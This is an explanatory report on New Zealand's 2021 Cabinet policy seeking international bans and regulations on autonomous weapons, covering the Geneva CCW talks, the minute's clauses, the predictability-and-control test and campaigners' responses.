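# New Zealand's November 2021 policy on autonomous weapons, announced by Phil Twyford

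## What was announced on 30 November 2021, and what led to it?

On 30 November 2021 Phil Twyford, New Zealand's Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control, announced that the country would push for new international law to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. For the previous eight years, successive governments had declined to back any such law. The announcement came about two weeks before a conference in Geneva where states would decide the next goal of their long-running talks on these weapons.

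In his statement, which Inside Government carried in full, Twyford promised support for "new, legally-binding prohibitions, rules and limits". He wanted a convention or treaty and meant to pursue it in the UN talks in Geneva, though he kept open the option of working through a separate coalition of states and experts. He said that letting machines decide to take a human life was "abhorrent and inconsistent with New Zealand's interests and values". He also gave assurances that New Zealand's forces would still be able to operate with those of partners such as Australia and the United States, and that its technology companies would remain free to pursue peaceful uses of AI.

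A Cabinet committee chaired by the Prime Minister, Jacinda Ardern, had approved the policy on 16 November. The committee agreed to seek a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot sufficiently predict or control, and controls on other autonomous weapons.

New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the minute of ministers' decision, defines an autonomous weapons system (AWS) as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This broad definition covers weapons that target objects as well as people, and ministers noted that these weapons range from existing systems they regard as acceptable to future ones that would work completely outside human control. Ship-mounted guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles are a common example of the existing kind. Campaigners usually use "killer robots" more narrowly, to mean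 weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", their term for a person's real control over each use of force. Twyford acknowledged in Newshub's *New Zealand Government pushes for international ban on 'killer robots'* (2021) that no single definition exists.

He also said the evidence suggested that nobody was yet deploying fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. That was already open to dispute. The Nation Thailand, in its coverage of the announcement, cited a United Nations account of drones hunting down soldiers in Libya in 2020. Those drones could operate without human control, but a person may have been directing them at the time.

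### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1981 UN treaty that bans or restricts certain weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2016 they set up a working group, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any member can attend. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Every five years the members hold a Review Conference, which sets the group's next mandate. One was due in December 2021, when the existing mandate ran out.

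Members disagreed about whether they needed new law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* reports that Russia considered existing law sufficient, while the United States promoted a code of conduct. Many states wanted binding rules, and the International Committee of the Red Cross joined them in May 2021. On 2 December, two days after Twyford spoke, the group opened its last session before the conference. New Zealand's diplomats could therefore arrive with a settled position and instructions to seek a "forward-leaning mandate", but the conference ended without agreement to negotiate a treaty.

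### Twyford and the disarmament portfolio

New Zealand's foreign ministry believed in 2020 that no other country had a standalone disarmament portfolio. The portfolio dates from June 1987, when Parliament passed the law that made New Zealand a nuclear-free zone. By then, the United States had suspended its security obligations to New Zealand because the country refused to admit nuclear-armed ships, so the portfolio has been associated from the start with a willingness to fall out with allies on principle. A National-led government abolished it in 2011, and a Labour-led one restored it in 2018 under Winston Peters, who was also foreign minister.

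Twyford took over on 6 November 2020. Before entering Parliament for Labour in 2008, he had been a journalist, a union organiser and the founding director of Oxfam New Zealand. His bill to ban depleted uranium munitions and armour failed on a tied vote in 2012. After the 2020 election he lost his seat in Cabinet but remained a minister outside it. He could bring a proposal to his colleagues and attend the committee that considered it, as he did on 16 November 2021, but he needed more senior ministers to agree. He was also Minister of State for Trade and Export Growth, which made him responsible for helping New Zealand firms sell abroad while he sought limits on military AI.

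Twyford saw the disarmament role as diplomatic. When a student journalist asked him in May 2021 about disarmament within New Zealand, he replied that "my role is purely international". The exchange appears in Currie's *Peace-loving Professor Pans Parliamentarian for Lukewarm Take on KILLER ROBOTS* (2021), a report on a lecture Twyford gave at the University of Otago. In the lecture, he said that the government opposed all autonomous weapons in principle but had to compromise in practice, while insisting on "a line which shouldn't be crossed".

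### From "listening mode" to a policy

Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the announcement as a long time coming. It said New Zealand officials had been "in listening mode" for years. Officials had used that phrase themselves at the second CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in April 2015, according to the Campaign's *New Zealand experts weigh in*. At the first meeting, in 2014, they had at least made a brief statement that identified human control as a subject for further work.

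Murray McCully, then foreign minister, had told campaigners in July 2013 that the government had no firm policy yet and would develop one. In August 2015 it still had none, and McCully said New Zealand would take a position together with other governments once they better understood the weapons' likely impact and how to separate "automated" from "autonomous" ones. There was some sense in waiting, since the technology was immature and the boundary is hard to draw. But it meant New Zealand would not lead other governments on the issue, as it had helped to do in earlier campaigns, including the one that produced the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions.

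By 2019 the government had a view close to the opposite of the one Twyford later announced. In April, Peters, then disarmament minister, told campaigners in a letter that the law "already sets limits" on these weapons. He meant to rely on those existing rules to keep them under meaningful human control. At a hearing the next month, members of Parliament's foreign affairs committee urged officials to take a principled stand. The government's position had not changed by August 2020, when the campaign's national coordinator complained about it in Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Killer robots growing support for ban but New Zealand's stance remains weak*. By then thirty states were calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but New Zealand was not.

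So the 2021 decision did more than fill a gap. It reversed a stated view that existing law would do.

### How the government made the policy in 2021

The first public sign of the change was the government's disarmament strategy for 2021 and 2022, launched earlier in 2021, which Twyford later said had signalled the new policy. In a copy that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) released with its *Disarmament and Arms Control Strategies* (2025), officials promise to work closely with civil society, academics and think tanks, and to seek the views of Māori and young people.

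Consultation followed through the year. In April Twyford addressed a symposium of New Zealand and international experts. He also gave lectures at universities around the country, including Otago, and spoke with New Zealand's main allies. The Defence Force and other government agencies also took part, but officials did that work out of public view, so much less is known about it.

The AI Forum, an industry body, organised an evening meeting for the technology sector in Auckland on 21 June. In the invitation, *Forming New Zealand's policy approach to autonomous weapons systems* (2021), Tech New Zealand credited Twyford with having "accelerated the pace of policy development" and offered members a discussion with him and with Katy Donnelly, who led MFAT's work on the subject. It asked them to consider whether regulation could affect the technology they were developing, what degree of human control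 ethics required, and how New Zealand could stop others from using its technology to do harm. It also warned that regulation might unintentionally hurt innovation. Peace Movement Aotearoa had listed the AI Forum among the supporters of its campaign the year before, so this should not be read as an industry lobbying against a ban.

In August Twyford hosted a "Dialogue on Autonomous Weapons Systems and Human Control" at Parliament, with speakers from the New Zealand Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and other groups. In a 10 August Twitter post about the event, reproduced by the public broadcaster RNZ (2021), he called weapons without human control "unconscionable" and said New Zealand was committed to "regulating and banning" them internationally. Cabinet ministers did not agree to such a policy until three months later. The remaining events moved online because the Delta variant of Covid-19 had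 reached New Zealand. They included a youth consultation and, at the end of September, the handover of the campaign's petition.

New Zealand's diplomats had also become more active. In 2021, according to Bruun, they joined Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg and Mexico in a joint submission to the expert group. Several of these states were among the strongest advocates of a treaty. Bruun cites the submission as an example of the argument that complying with humanitarian law requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines.

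Human Rights Watch credited the outcome to both Twyford and eight years of pressure from the campaign. The pressure surely mattered, since it kept the subject before Parliament and supplied many of the arguments. But the change of minister looks like the more immediate cause, because campaigners had also pressed McCully and Peters, without success, and the policy came within thirteen months of Twyford's appointment. The Red Cross's call for binding rules in May 2021 probably helped by making the position easier to present as mainstream.

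### The public survey

MFAT commissioned a public opinion survey in 2021 to inform the policy, according to its web page *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The polling company Colmar Brunton questioned 2,000 people. According to Human Rights Watch, 72% opposed the use of autonomous weapons systems. Opposition was 81% among women and 62% among men. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every age, ethnic, regional, income and education group surveyed.

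For a random sample of that size, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so neither the overall majority nor the gap between women and men is likely to be due to chance. It is harder to tell how firmly people held these opinions, because few of them had probably thought much about the subject, and answers to questions about unfamiliar technology tend to depend on the wording.

Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports an online survey of 20,505 adults in 28 countries, carried out for the campaign between November 2020 and January 2021. On average, 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. Both this survey and the New Zealand one, which found 72% opposed, are good evidence that most people were opposed. But different companies ran them separately, so the eleven-point difference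 is only weak evidence that opposition was stronger in New Zealand.

### The argument that allies and industry stood in the way

New Zealand still had no policy on autonomous weapons in August 2021, even though ministers and the public were both against them. Three University of Canterbury academics considered why in *New Zealand could take a global lead in controlling the development of 'killer robots'* (Moses, Ford and Troath, 2021). The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, published the article on 19 August, shortly after the dialogue at Parliament. They observed that Twyford's statements tended to waver between "bullish and reserved", and their explanation was "politics and economics".

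The political part concerns allies. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in robotics, AI and autonomy, and a central aim of their strategy was to build systems that let forces coordinate more closely on the battlefield. A small military that wants to operate with them has to be able to work with those systems. If New Zealand led a movement to ban or regulate such systems, its forces might be shut out of joint exercises where partners were testing or using the technology. According to the paper, New Zealand was also already under pressure to take a harder line on China, and its foreign affairs and defence ministries were unlikely to risk further discord.

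The economic part concerns technology with both civilian and military uses. New Zealand companies and universities work on computer vision, robotics and swarm intelligence (coordinating many machines), and someone elsewhere could build any of these into a weapon. A similar argument was already under way about Rocket Lab, a US-owned company that launches American military payloads from New Zealand. The authors acknowledged that many engineers favoured regulation, but that others were drawn to the rewards of military-related work.

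They concluded that hopes of another "anti-nuclear moment" were premature, and saw little evidence that public opinion would shift the government from its "conservative and watchful position". They recommended that the government survey the relevant research in New Zealand, find out which autonomous technologies Australia and the United States were likely to deploy, and talk more openly with industry and defence partners.

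Much of this was inference. The article names no ally that had objected and no exercise from which New Zealand risked being excluded. Contrary to its forecast, within three months the government had left its watchful position and committed itself to seeking a treaty. Its diagnosis was more accurate. The article had singled out two interests, interoperability with defence partners and the freedom of the technology sector, and Twyford promised to protect both on 30 November. Those interests did not prevent a policy, but ministers evidently wrote it with both in mind.

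## What did Cabinet agree, and for what reasons?

Ministers agreed to seek a ban on some autonomous weapons and controls on the rest, but they did not treat these weapons as bad in themselves. They thought some could be militarily useful, and they wanted rules partly so that armed forces could gain those benefits.

In New Zealand, a Cabinet paper proposes a decision and a Cabinet minute records what ministers decided, as the McGuinness Institute (2025), a think tank, explains. The paper on autonomous weapons was Twyford's, but the minute, ERS-21-MIN-0046, is the better guide to what became policy. Eight ministers attended the External Relations and Security Committee meeting that approved the policy.

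Full Cabinet dealt with the committee's recent work on 22 November. In the copy of that minute in *National Security Intelligence Priorities* (2022), released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, officials blanked out everything except an item on intelligence as out of scope. But MFAT's *Proactive Release* lists the same minute number, CAB-21-MIN-0482, for the autonomous weapons policy. So Cabinet confirmed the policy eight days before Twyford announced it.

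Twyford's Cabinet paper proposed a policy that would keep New Zealand secure and ensure that society benefited from new technologies, including AI, according to a library catalogue's summary. *Ensom Prize 2024*, a winning student essay (Dickason, 2024), quotes page 7 of the paper as calling for "sufficiently specific rules or limits". The minute instead uses the vaguer wording "new and adequate". The paper's page 5 refers to an Emerging Technologies Working Group, which officials had set up in April 2021 to work out how to manage the national security risks and opportunities of new technology, according to *Official Information Act request relating to the DPMC Emerging Technologies Working Group* (Lynch, 2022).

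Ministers "noted" some points in the minute as background and "agreed" to others as decisions. The points they noted include the definition of an autonomous weapon, the military benefits and the risks. They agreed to a position in nine clauses, numbered 5.1 to 5.9.

### The nine clauses

Clause 5.1 records an "urgent need" for new rules and limits on the development and use of autonomous weapons, "including to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits". A campaigner against these weapons would not have included the last phrase, which treats their military benefits as worth realising. The clause mentions only development and use, whereas the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions also bans producing, stockpiling and transferring those weapons. Ministers did not ask for such provisions, though they did not rule them out.

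In clause 5.2 ministers committed New Zealand to advocate for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or something with the same force. They also agreed to support interim measures, such as non-binding guidelines, declarations or norms, "without prejudice" to binding rules later. This legal phrase means that New Zealand could sign a voluntary declaration and still insist that it was no substitute for a treaty. That condition applies only to New Zealand, however, and campaigners worried that other states would use voluntary measures to delay a treaty.

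Clauses 5.3 to 5.5 deal with the content of the rules. Clause 5.3 calls for "appropriately nuanced" prohibitions and controls, on the grounds that weapons with different degrees of autonomy may need different rules. Clause 5.4 calls for an "express prohibition" on weapons that fail a test of predictability and control. "Express" means that states would write the ban into the treaty rather than leave it to be inferred from general principles. Clause 5.4 also calls for controls on the remaining weapons. Clause 5.5 largely repeats this, but adds that the controls may take the form of "positive obligations", which are duties to do something, such as testing a weapon in realistic conditions or limiting where it operates.

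Clause 5.5 sets the standard for the weapons that stay legal: "sufficient human control or oversight throughout the lifecycle of the weapon system". Because the duty covers a weapon's whole life, it applies to designers and testers as well as the soldiers who use it. This breadth may also weaken the duty at the moment of attack, since a state could argue that careful design and testing supply enough human control even if nobody supervises the weapon once it is in the air. The word "or" could also weaken the duty, because watching a weapon is less demanding than controlling it. The campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", does not appear in the minute.

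Under clause 5.6, New Zealand would support stronger weapons reviews, the legal checks that states make on new weapons. MFAT's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), the fullest official explanation of the policy, gives reasons for thinking that reviews will not be enough. States have no common standards for them and need not share the results. It is also unclear how reliably a review can predict what an autonomous weapon will do on a given occasion. This last problem is the hardest to fix because, even if governments agreed on standards and published their findings, a system's average performance in tests would still be a poor guide to one attack in an unfamiliar place.

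The remaining clauses are about diplomacy. New Zealand would seek a "forward-leaning mandate" for the expert group at the December conference (5.7), stay open to other opportunities (5.8) and try to lead a coalition of states, experts and civil society groups (5.9). Ministers did not specify whether "forward-leaning" meant a mandate to negotiate a treaty or only to discuss its contents, so diplomats could accept the weaker version. They also set no deadline for leaving the Geneva talks if these stalled. They agreed to work in other credible forums "that emerge", but did not promise to start one.

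Ministers also noted that officials had formed an informal working group to fill in the details, so Cabinet had settled the policy's direction before anyone had worked out its central terms. According to MFAT's policy page, the ministry set up a group with the same purpose in 2022. It combined officials from MFAT, the Ministry of Defence, the Defence Force and the police with up to eight people from industry, universities, civil society and Māori communities. MFAT planned four one-day online meetings over an initial twelve months.

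### The test for prohibition

New Zealand wants to ban autonomous weapons that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements". Most of the policy's substance depends on how one reads this phrase, but the Cabinet minute doesn't define any of its terms.

"Predictable" could mean that a weapon performs in the field as it did in testing, or that the person launching it can foresee what it will hit. A drone might be predictable in the first sense because it recognises trucks with the same accuracy every time, while its operator has no idea whether those trucks will be carrying soldiers or refugees. The second meaning is probably preferable, because the law is mainly concerned with foreseeing the effects of an attack. MFAT moved towards that meaning in 2024, when its statement to the expert group referred to weapons "with effects that cannot be anticipated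 or controlled".

"Controllable" might require that someone can call off an attack, or only that someone can set limits beforehand on the weapon's targets, area and running time. A weapon that loses its radio link, as many will in a war with heavy jamming, can still obey those limits but cannot receive an order to stop.

The "or" between "predictable" and "controllable" is ambiguous. It could mean that New Zealand would ban a weapon only if it was neither predictable enough nor controllable enough, or that failing either test would be sufficient for a ban. The second reading is too strict, because the same test would also rule out artillery shells. Nobody can recall a shell once it is fired, but shells are lawful because gunners know roughly where they will land. The sensible interpretation is that more of one quality can partly make up for less of the other, and that a weapon fails when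 the two together are not enough for its users to meet their obligations.

The legal obligations are clearer. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and avoid strikes whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. In its 2024 submission, MFAT doubts that machines can do all of this. A fighter who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected within seconds, and recognising this takes judgement. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage means assessing a whole operation as it changes, which is hard to program. MFAT also raises human rights law, since a machine's choice of target may be arbitrary or reflect biased data.

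Using a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already illegal, so the legal half of the test could be seen as circular and a new ban as adding nothing. Peters took roughly this view in 2019. The best reply is that the general rules let each state judge its own weapons in private, through reviews that follow no common standard. A specific ban would give states a shared line to argue about and make it easier to accuse one of crossing it. That gain is real but smaller than the word "ban" suggests, and most of it would depend on whether negotiators could define "sufficiently" in a way that outsiders can check.

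The ethical half could add more, because a weapon might satisfy the law and still be wrong to use. But ministers did not list any ethical requirements or decide who would judge whether a weapon met them. MFAT mentions human dignity, including that of enemy fighters, and moral responsibility for killing, and acknowledges that views differ. The wording has also changed since 2021, when the requirements were legal "or" ethical. The 2024 submission calls for a ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law "and fail to meet relevant ethical requirements". Taken literally, this would not ban a weapon that failed only one of the two. The difference would matter a great deal in a treaty, but it may just be loose drafting, since the submission also describes acceptable weapons as those that meet both.

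The test, including its ethical half, concerns how well people can predict and control a weapon, not what the weapon attacks. The Red Cross's own recommendations, made in May 2021, addressed targeting as well as unpredictability, according to conference notes by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. New Zealand's test contains no separate ban on weapons that target people, and campaigners immediately criticised the omission.

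### Two illustrations

Neither of the following examples comes from the minute, but they show how the test might work.

Some New Zealand navy ships carry the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends a ship at close range. NZDF (2025), a Defence Force reply to an information request, describes it as the only autonomous weapon the force employs and says it has been in service for decades. In automatic mode, such a gun fires without waiting for a person, who would often be too slow. It still passes the test fairly comfortably, because it fires at fast objects heading for the ship, its range is short, the crew decide when to switch it on, and there are usually few civilians nearby. A questioner on a UK Parliament committee similarly argued that something close to full autonomy could be compatible with humanitarian law if a weapon only defends a ship in an obvious battle. New Zealand would regulate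 such a gun, perhaps by requiring the crew to check for civilian aircraft before turning on automatic mode.

A group of armed drones would very likely fail the test on both prediction and control if it searched several hundred square kilometres for four days, chose its own targets and kept adjusting its software according to what it found. By the third day, the drones would no longer be running exactly the software that engineers had tested. The commander who launched them could not have known who would be in the area, and so could not have weighed the likely harm to civilians. If the enemy jammed their communications, nobody could call them back.

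The case for banning the same drones would be much weaker if the engineers froze the software before launch and the commander limited them to attacking tanks in an empty stretch of desert for one hour. Whether a weapon is predictable enough depends on where and for how long people use it, yet New Zealand's proposed ban applies to "systems". Negotiators would have to decide whether to outlaw a type of machine or certain ways of using it, and the minute offers no guidance on this.

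### Why this was not a ban on all autonomous weapons

Diplomats call this combination of bans and regulations a two-tier approach. Press coverage tended to mention only the bans. Newshub reported in its headline that New Zealand was pushing for an "international ban on 'killer robots'". RNZ's *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots* (2021) has an accurate headline, but its first sentence describes a treaty "banning the use of killer robots", and it then uses that term as a synonym for autonomous weapons in general. Human Rights Watch (2021) also wrote of a decision "to commit to a ban", though it noted in the same piece that the policy combined prohibitions with positive obligations.

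These descriptions are defensible if "killer robot" means only a weapon outside meaningful human control, but they are wrong about autonomous weapons as ministers defined them. A complete ban on those would have required the navy to stop using its Phalanx guns automatically. Twyford spoke of laws to "ban and regulate", and a later government explicitly rejected a blanket ban.

### The stated reasons

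Ministers noted that unregulated autonomous weapons would present "serious legal, ethical and security risks", and that these risks generally grow with the degree of autonomy. The minute does not explain the risks further.

The 2024 submission sets out legal and security concerns. The legal concerns are that machines may misjudge targets, and that the law loses much of its force if no person is answerable for an unlawful attack. The security concerns are that governments may go to war more readily when machines do the fighting, and that the weapons will spread. The submission calls it "almost certain" that armed groups outside any state's control will eventually obtain them. It also foresees police forces using them at home and authoritarian governments turning them on their own citizens.

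The claim that risk grows with autonomy is only roughly true. A Phalanx in automatic mode needs no human decision for each shot, yet it is less worrying than a slower, more closely supervised weapon in a crowded city. The target, the place and the duration probably matter as much as the degree of autonomy. Ministers qualified the claim with "generally", and the prohibition test avoids the problem by not mentioning autonomy levels.

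Against the risks, ministers noted that some autonomous weapons offer military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners are pursuing them. Twyford's two public assurances, on interoperability with those partners and on the technology sector, are not among the nine clauses, but they reflect a lasting concern within government. RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024) quotes a January 2024 briefing in which ministers were told to preserve access to technology relevant to national security and working with security partners.

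### Are the reasons consistent?

Wanting the benefits of a technology is mostly compatible with banning its most dangerous forms, and clear rules may make it easier for a law-abiding military to adopt the rest.

Twyford's word "abhorrent" is harder to reconcile with Cabinet's test. If letting machines decide to kill is wrong in itself, better engineering cannot make it right. A sentry gun that reliably shot every armed person who entered a marked zone could be highly predictable, but it would still select whom to kill. New Zealand should want to ban it by Twyford's reasoning, yet it might be legal under Cabinet's test, depending on what the undefined "ethical requirements" include.

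Twyford's moral argument supports a wider ban than the one his colleagues approved, so his talk of compromise in his Otago lecture seems accurate. One can narrow the gap by arguing that the soldiers who set up the gun made the decision to kill, and that the machine only carried it out. Delegation would then be abhorrent only when people no longer know what they have decided, which is close to a test of predictability and control. But this account of what a decision is can be contested, and the minute gives no sign that ministers adopted it.

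The promise to the technology sector is easier to keep, because a weapons treaty need not restrict peaceful research. MFAT argues that the sector could benefit from regulation, since a disaster with uncontrollable weapons could turn the public against AI in general. Limits on "development" would cause difficulties if they covered components that also have civilian uses, such as software for coordinating groups of drones, and ministers did not specify where those limits would stop.

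The assurance about interoperability is the most likely to fail. Twyford said the policy "shows it is possible" to address the risks while continuing to work with defence partners, but no policy could show that before states had agreed on what to ban. The assurance will hold as long as every autonomous weapon that Australia and the United States deploy is regulated rather than banned. The cluster munitions treaty lets members take part in joint operations with countries that have not joined, though members may not use the banned weapons. New Zealand could ask for a similar provision, which would help with joint exercises, but less so if a partner's weapons shared targeting data and software with New Zealand's own ships and aircraft, as closely integrated forces increasingly do. The minute does not specify whether, in that case, New Zealand would give up the ban or the integration.

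## How did campaigners and politicians respond?

Campaigners welcomed the policy but immediately called for a ban on weapons that target people, firmer opposition to voluntary agreements, and a New Zealand law. Human Rights Watch also wanted governments to move treaty negotiations out of the CCW. Politicians outside the government seem to have said little in public, apart from the Green MP Golriz Ghahraman, who also called for a domestic law.

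Edwina Hughes, who coordinates the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the group was "impressed by the effort" behind the policy and called it a good basis to move forward. In her statement, *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*, she also asked New Zealand to help prepare a proposal for the December meetings in Geneva so that states could begin negotiating a treaty. This request was more specific than the "forward-leaning mandate" ministers had approved. Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition, saw the policy as further evidence of momentum towards a treaty and congratulated the New Zealand campaigners.

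Human Rights Watch was pleased that the government had "come off the fence", and wanted a plan of action to follow. Its arms expert Mary Wareham praised the proposal as "thorough" in a Washington Post report that The Nation Thailand carried, but warned that New Zealand could not lead alone. She wanted it to form a core group with like-minded countries.

Twyford answered several of the criticisms in an interview with Newsroom, a New Zealand news site.

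### Weapons that target people

Suppose an army builds a small drone that recognises people carrying rifles. An operator sends it over one square kilometre of trenches for twenty minutes and can call it back at any time. Civilians left the area months ago, and in tests the drone almost never mistook anything else for an armed soldier. Because it is predictable and controllable, the drone might well pass Cabinet's test, unless it failed the ethical half. The campaign would ban it because software selects a human being to kill.

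The day after Twyford's announcement, Human Rights Watch (2021) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published a briefing paper arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons. They were concerned that machines might misread surrender. They also raised the problem of biased data, as New Zealand's diplomats had already done in Geneva.

These are good reasons to doubt that the drone would work as well as its makers hope, but they don't require a separate ban. Shooting surrendering soldiers breaks humanitarian law, so a drone that does it should already fail Cabinet's test.

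The argument from dignity would apply even to a drone that made no mistakes. The briefing paper quotes the scholar Peter Asaro, who holds that dignity depends on who decides to kill and how, as well as on the outcome. On his account, the decision-maker must recognise the target as human, understand what a death means and conclude that the killing is justified. Software can do none of this. However, an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider each victim either, and the drone's operator can decide whether to launch it, just as the crew can decide whether to fire. The dignity argument therefore seems weakest for short, closely confined attacks like this one. It becomes stronger as the launch and the killing move further apart, but so does the case for a ban under Cabinet's test.

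A better argument for the campaign's rule may be that it is easier to apply. Governments could argue for years about whether a weapon is "sufficiently" predictable, but it is usually clearer whether its makers designed it to look for people. In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended both bans, one on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and another on weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". It would regulate the rest, for instance by limiting them to targets that are military by nature. A drone that hunts tanks could therefore remain legal even though it kills the crews inside. The distinction isn't perfectly secure, since a software update might make the same drone hunt people.

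Twyford replied that New Zealand's policy was a starting point and that a treaty could go further. Nothing in the Cabinet minute prevents that. New Zealand's 2021 joint submission with Austria and others had also separated whether a weapon can be used lawfully from "should we use this weapon?", which leaves room for a government to object to a lawful weapon. But Cabinet had not instructed its diplomats to seek a ban on targeting people, and they were unlikely to prioritise one without instructions. In 2024 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) was still defining the proposed ban on autonomous weapons in terms of legal compliance and control.

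### Interim measures

The New Zealand campaign objected to Cabinet's support for non-binding measures, fearing that "aggressive states" would encourage them in order to delay effective action. Human Rights Watch likewise urged governments not to settle for a political declaration or a voluntary code of conduct.

When the expert group met on 2 December, its chair's draft report already recommended a political declaration (Reaching Critical Will, 2021). The United States wanted states to spend two years considering a code of conduct.

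Twyford told Newsroom that non-binding agreements can build support for a treaty, and he called them pragmatic. Such agreements can give governments practice in describing what they find acceptable, and a country that isn't ready to accept legal duties may still sign a declaration. The ICRC wants binding rules but also sees a place for shared policy standards and good-practice guidance, which it thinks can reinforce law.

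New Zealand used the phrase "without prejudice" to keep open the option of binding rules later. Portugal had done much the same that September, when it proposed a non-binding compendium of existing law, without prejudice to a treaty. Human Rights Watch reported that several opponents of a treaty took up the idea anyway. The Philippines called the exercise a "distraction". The campaign therefore had a recent example of a well-meant interim proposal helping a treaty's opponents.

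Even so, opponents were able to block a treaty at the December conference without a voluntary agreement. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the American code of conduct received little support, but the conference still failed to open negotiations because a few countries withheld consensus. The greater danger of interim measures is probably that undecided governments could sign a declaration and feel they had done enough. New Zealand could reduce that risk by supporting a declaration only if it included a commitment to negotiate, but ministers didn't set that condition.

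### The petition and a New Zealand law

The policy covered international rules and included no plan for domestic legislation. Campaigners had been asking for a law since Human Rights Day, 10 December 2020, when they launched the petition "Act Now on Killer Robots". It asked Parliament to ban the development, production and use of lethal autonomous weapons in New Zealand, and to urge the government to support a treaty. Twyford received the petition at an online event on 29 September 2021. Murray Overton, national director of the church aid agency Christian World Service (2021), spoke there and asked for immediate action on behalf of New Zealand and its Pacific neighbours.

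Two months later, the government had largely granted the request about a treaty. The campaign argued that New Zealand could pass the law without waiting for other countries, and that it should do so because a treaty would take years to negotiate and adopt. Human Rights Watch thought the proposal deserved cross-party support and would add momentum to the international effort.

Ghahraman compared such a law with New Zealand's nuclear-free legislation. The comparison supports the view that a small country need not wait for a treaty, since Parliament acted on its own in 1987 and the law became central to the country's reputation on disarmament. It also suggests a risk, because the dispute with the United States over nuclear ships damaged defence relations that the two countries fully repaired only decades later, as the Washington Post noted in its report on Twyford's policy.

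The two laws would also have different effects. The nuclear-free law kept out ships that an ally wanted to send. New Zealand had no known programme to build killer robots, so a ban would mainly affect future Defence Force purchases and companies and researchers whose work might end up in foreign weapons. It would also need a careful definition to avoid covering the navy's Phalanx guns. The University of Canterbury academics writing in The Conversation that August had considered domestic legislation possible, but expected it to face opposition from the same defence and commercial interests that were hindering an international ban. They thought the proposal might show that the government was not seriously committed to its position.

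Twyford put international action first without ruling out legislation. There is a reasonable case for that order, because a law written before a treaty might need rewriting to match it. New Zealand had done the same with cluster munitions, signing the treaty in 2008 and passing its law the following year. But that treaty took only 15 months to negotiate. On autonomous weapons, 42 states were still declaring themselves "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" in 2025, according to a later update from Stop Killer Robots. Waiting for a treaty may therefore delay a New Zealand law for a very long time.

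Parliament dealt with the petition slowly. A committee that did not usually handle disarmament held a hearing on 7 April 2022, and in June the petition passed to the Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee, which reported in November. That committee agreed that national legislation and guidelines should accompany the international work, but did not fully support the request for domestic action. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots issued a critical statement about the outcome that December.

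This fell short of a rejection, but it committed nobody to a bill or a date. The campaign was disappointed partly because every submission supporting the petition had stressed the need for domestic action. Those submissions included an open letter from AI researchers, a call from young people and a submission from the appointed members of the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control, which the nuclear-free law had created. The campaign also complained that the MPs had declined an updated briefing and, in one passage, had apparently confused autonomous search-and-rescue systems with weapons.

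### Whether to leave the Geneva talks

Human Rights Watch argued that the CCW had "served its time as an incubator" and that states should negotiate a treaty elsewhere. It favoured the kind of independent process that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

For both antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, one government invited others to negotiate after the CCW had failed to deal adequately with the weapon. Canada did so less than six months after a CCW conference declined to ban antipersonnel mines, and states adopted a treaty in September 1997, within a year of the process starting. Norway began the cluster munitions process in 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Both sets of negotiations allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. Nobody called a vote, but Human Rights Watch believes the possibility of one let governments aim higher, because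 no single country could block the result.

Its other suggestion was the UN General Assembly, where states negotiated the 2017 nuclear ban treaty and adopted it by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. Under the CCW's rules, the Netherlands' lone vote against would have blocked the treaty. A General Assembly treaty carries the UN's authority, which makes it harder for opponents to dismiss, but negotiating there tends to be slower and gives campaigners less access to the drafting.

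Negotiating outside the CCW would make a treaty easier to obtain but would probably leave out the countries investing most in these weapons. Human Rights Watch replies that a treaty can influence countries that never join. In 2021 it cited the United States, which had not joined the cluster munitions treaty but had used those weapons in only one strike since states adopted it. That is encouraging, though the United States later supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine. This influence may also be weaker for autonomous weapons, because investigators can identify a cluster bomb from its remains, but a drone's wreckage may not reveal whether a person or software chose the target.

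New Zealand's policy was partly in line with this argument, and Human Rights Watch welcomed its openness to other forums. But Canada and Norway had started the earlier processes, and New Zealand had not promised to start one. It did have experience of such a process, as it had belonged to the small core group behind the cluster munitions treaty and hosted one of the treaty's conferences in Wellington. An independent treaty would also test Twyford's promise about working with defence partners, since New Zealand might be bound by rules that the United States and Australia had not accepted.

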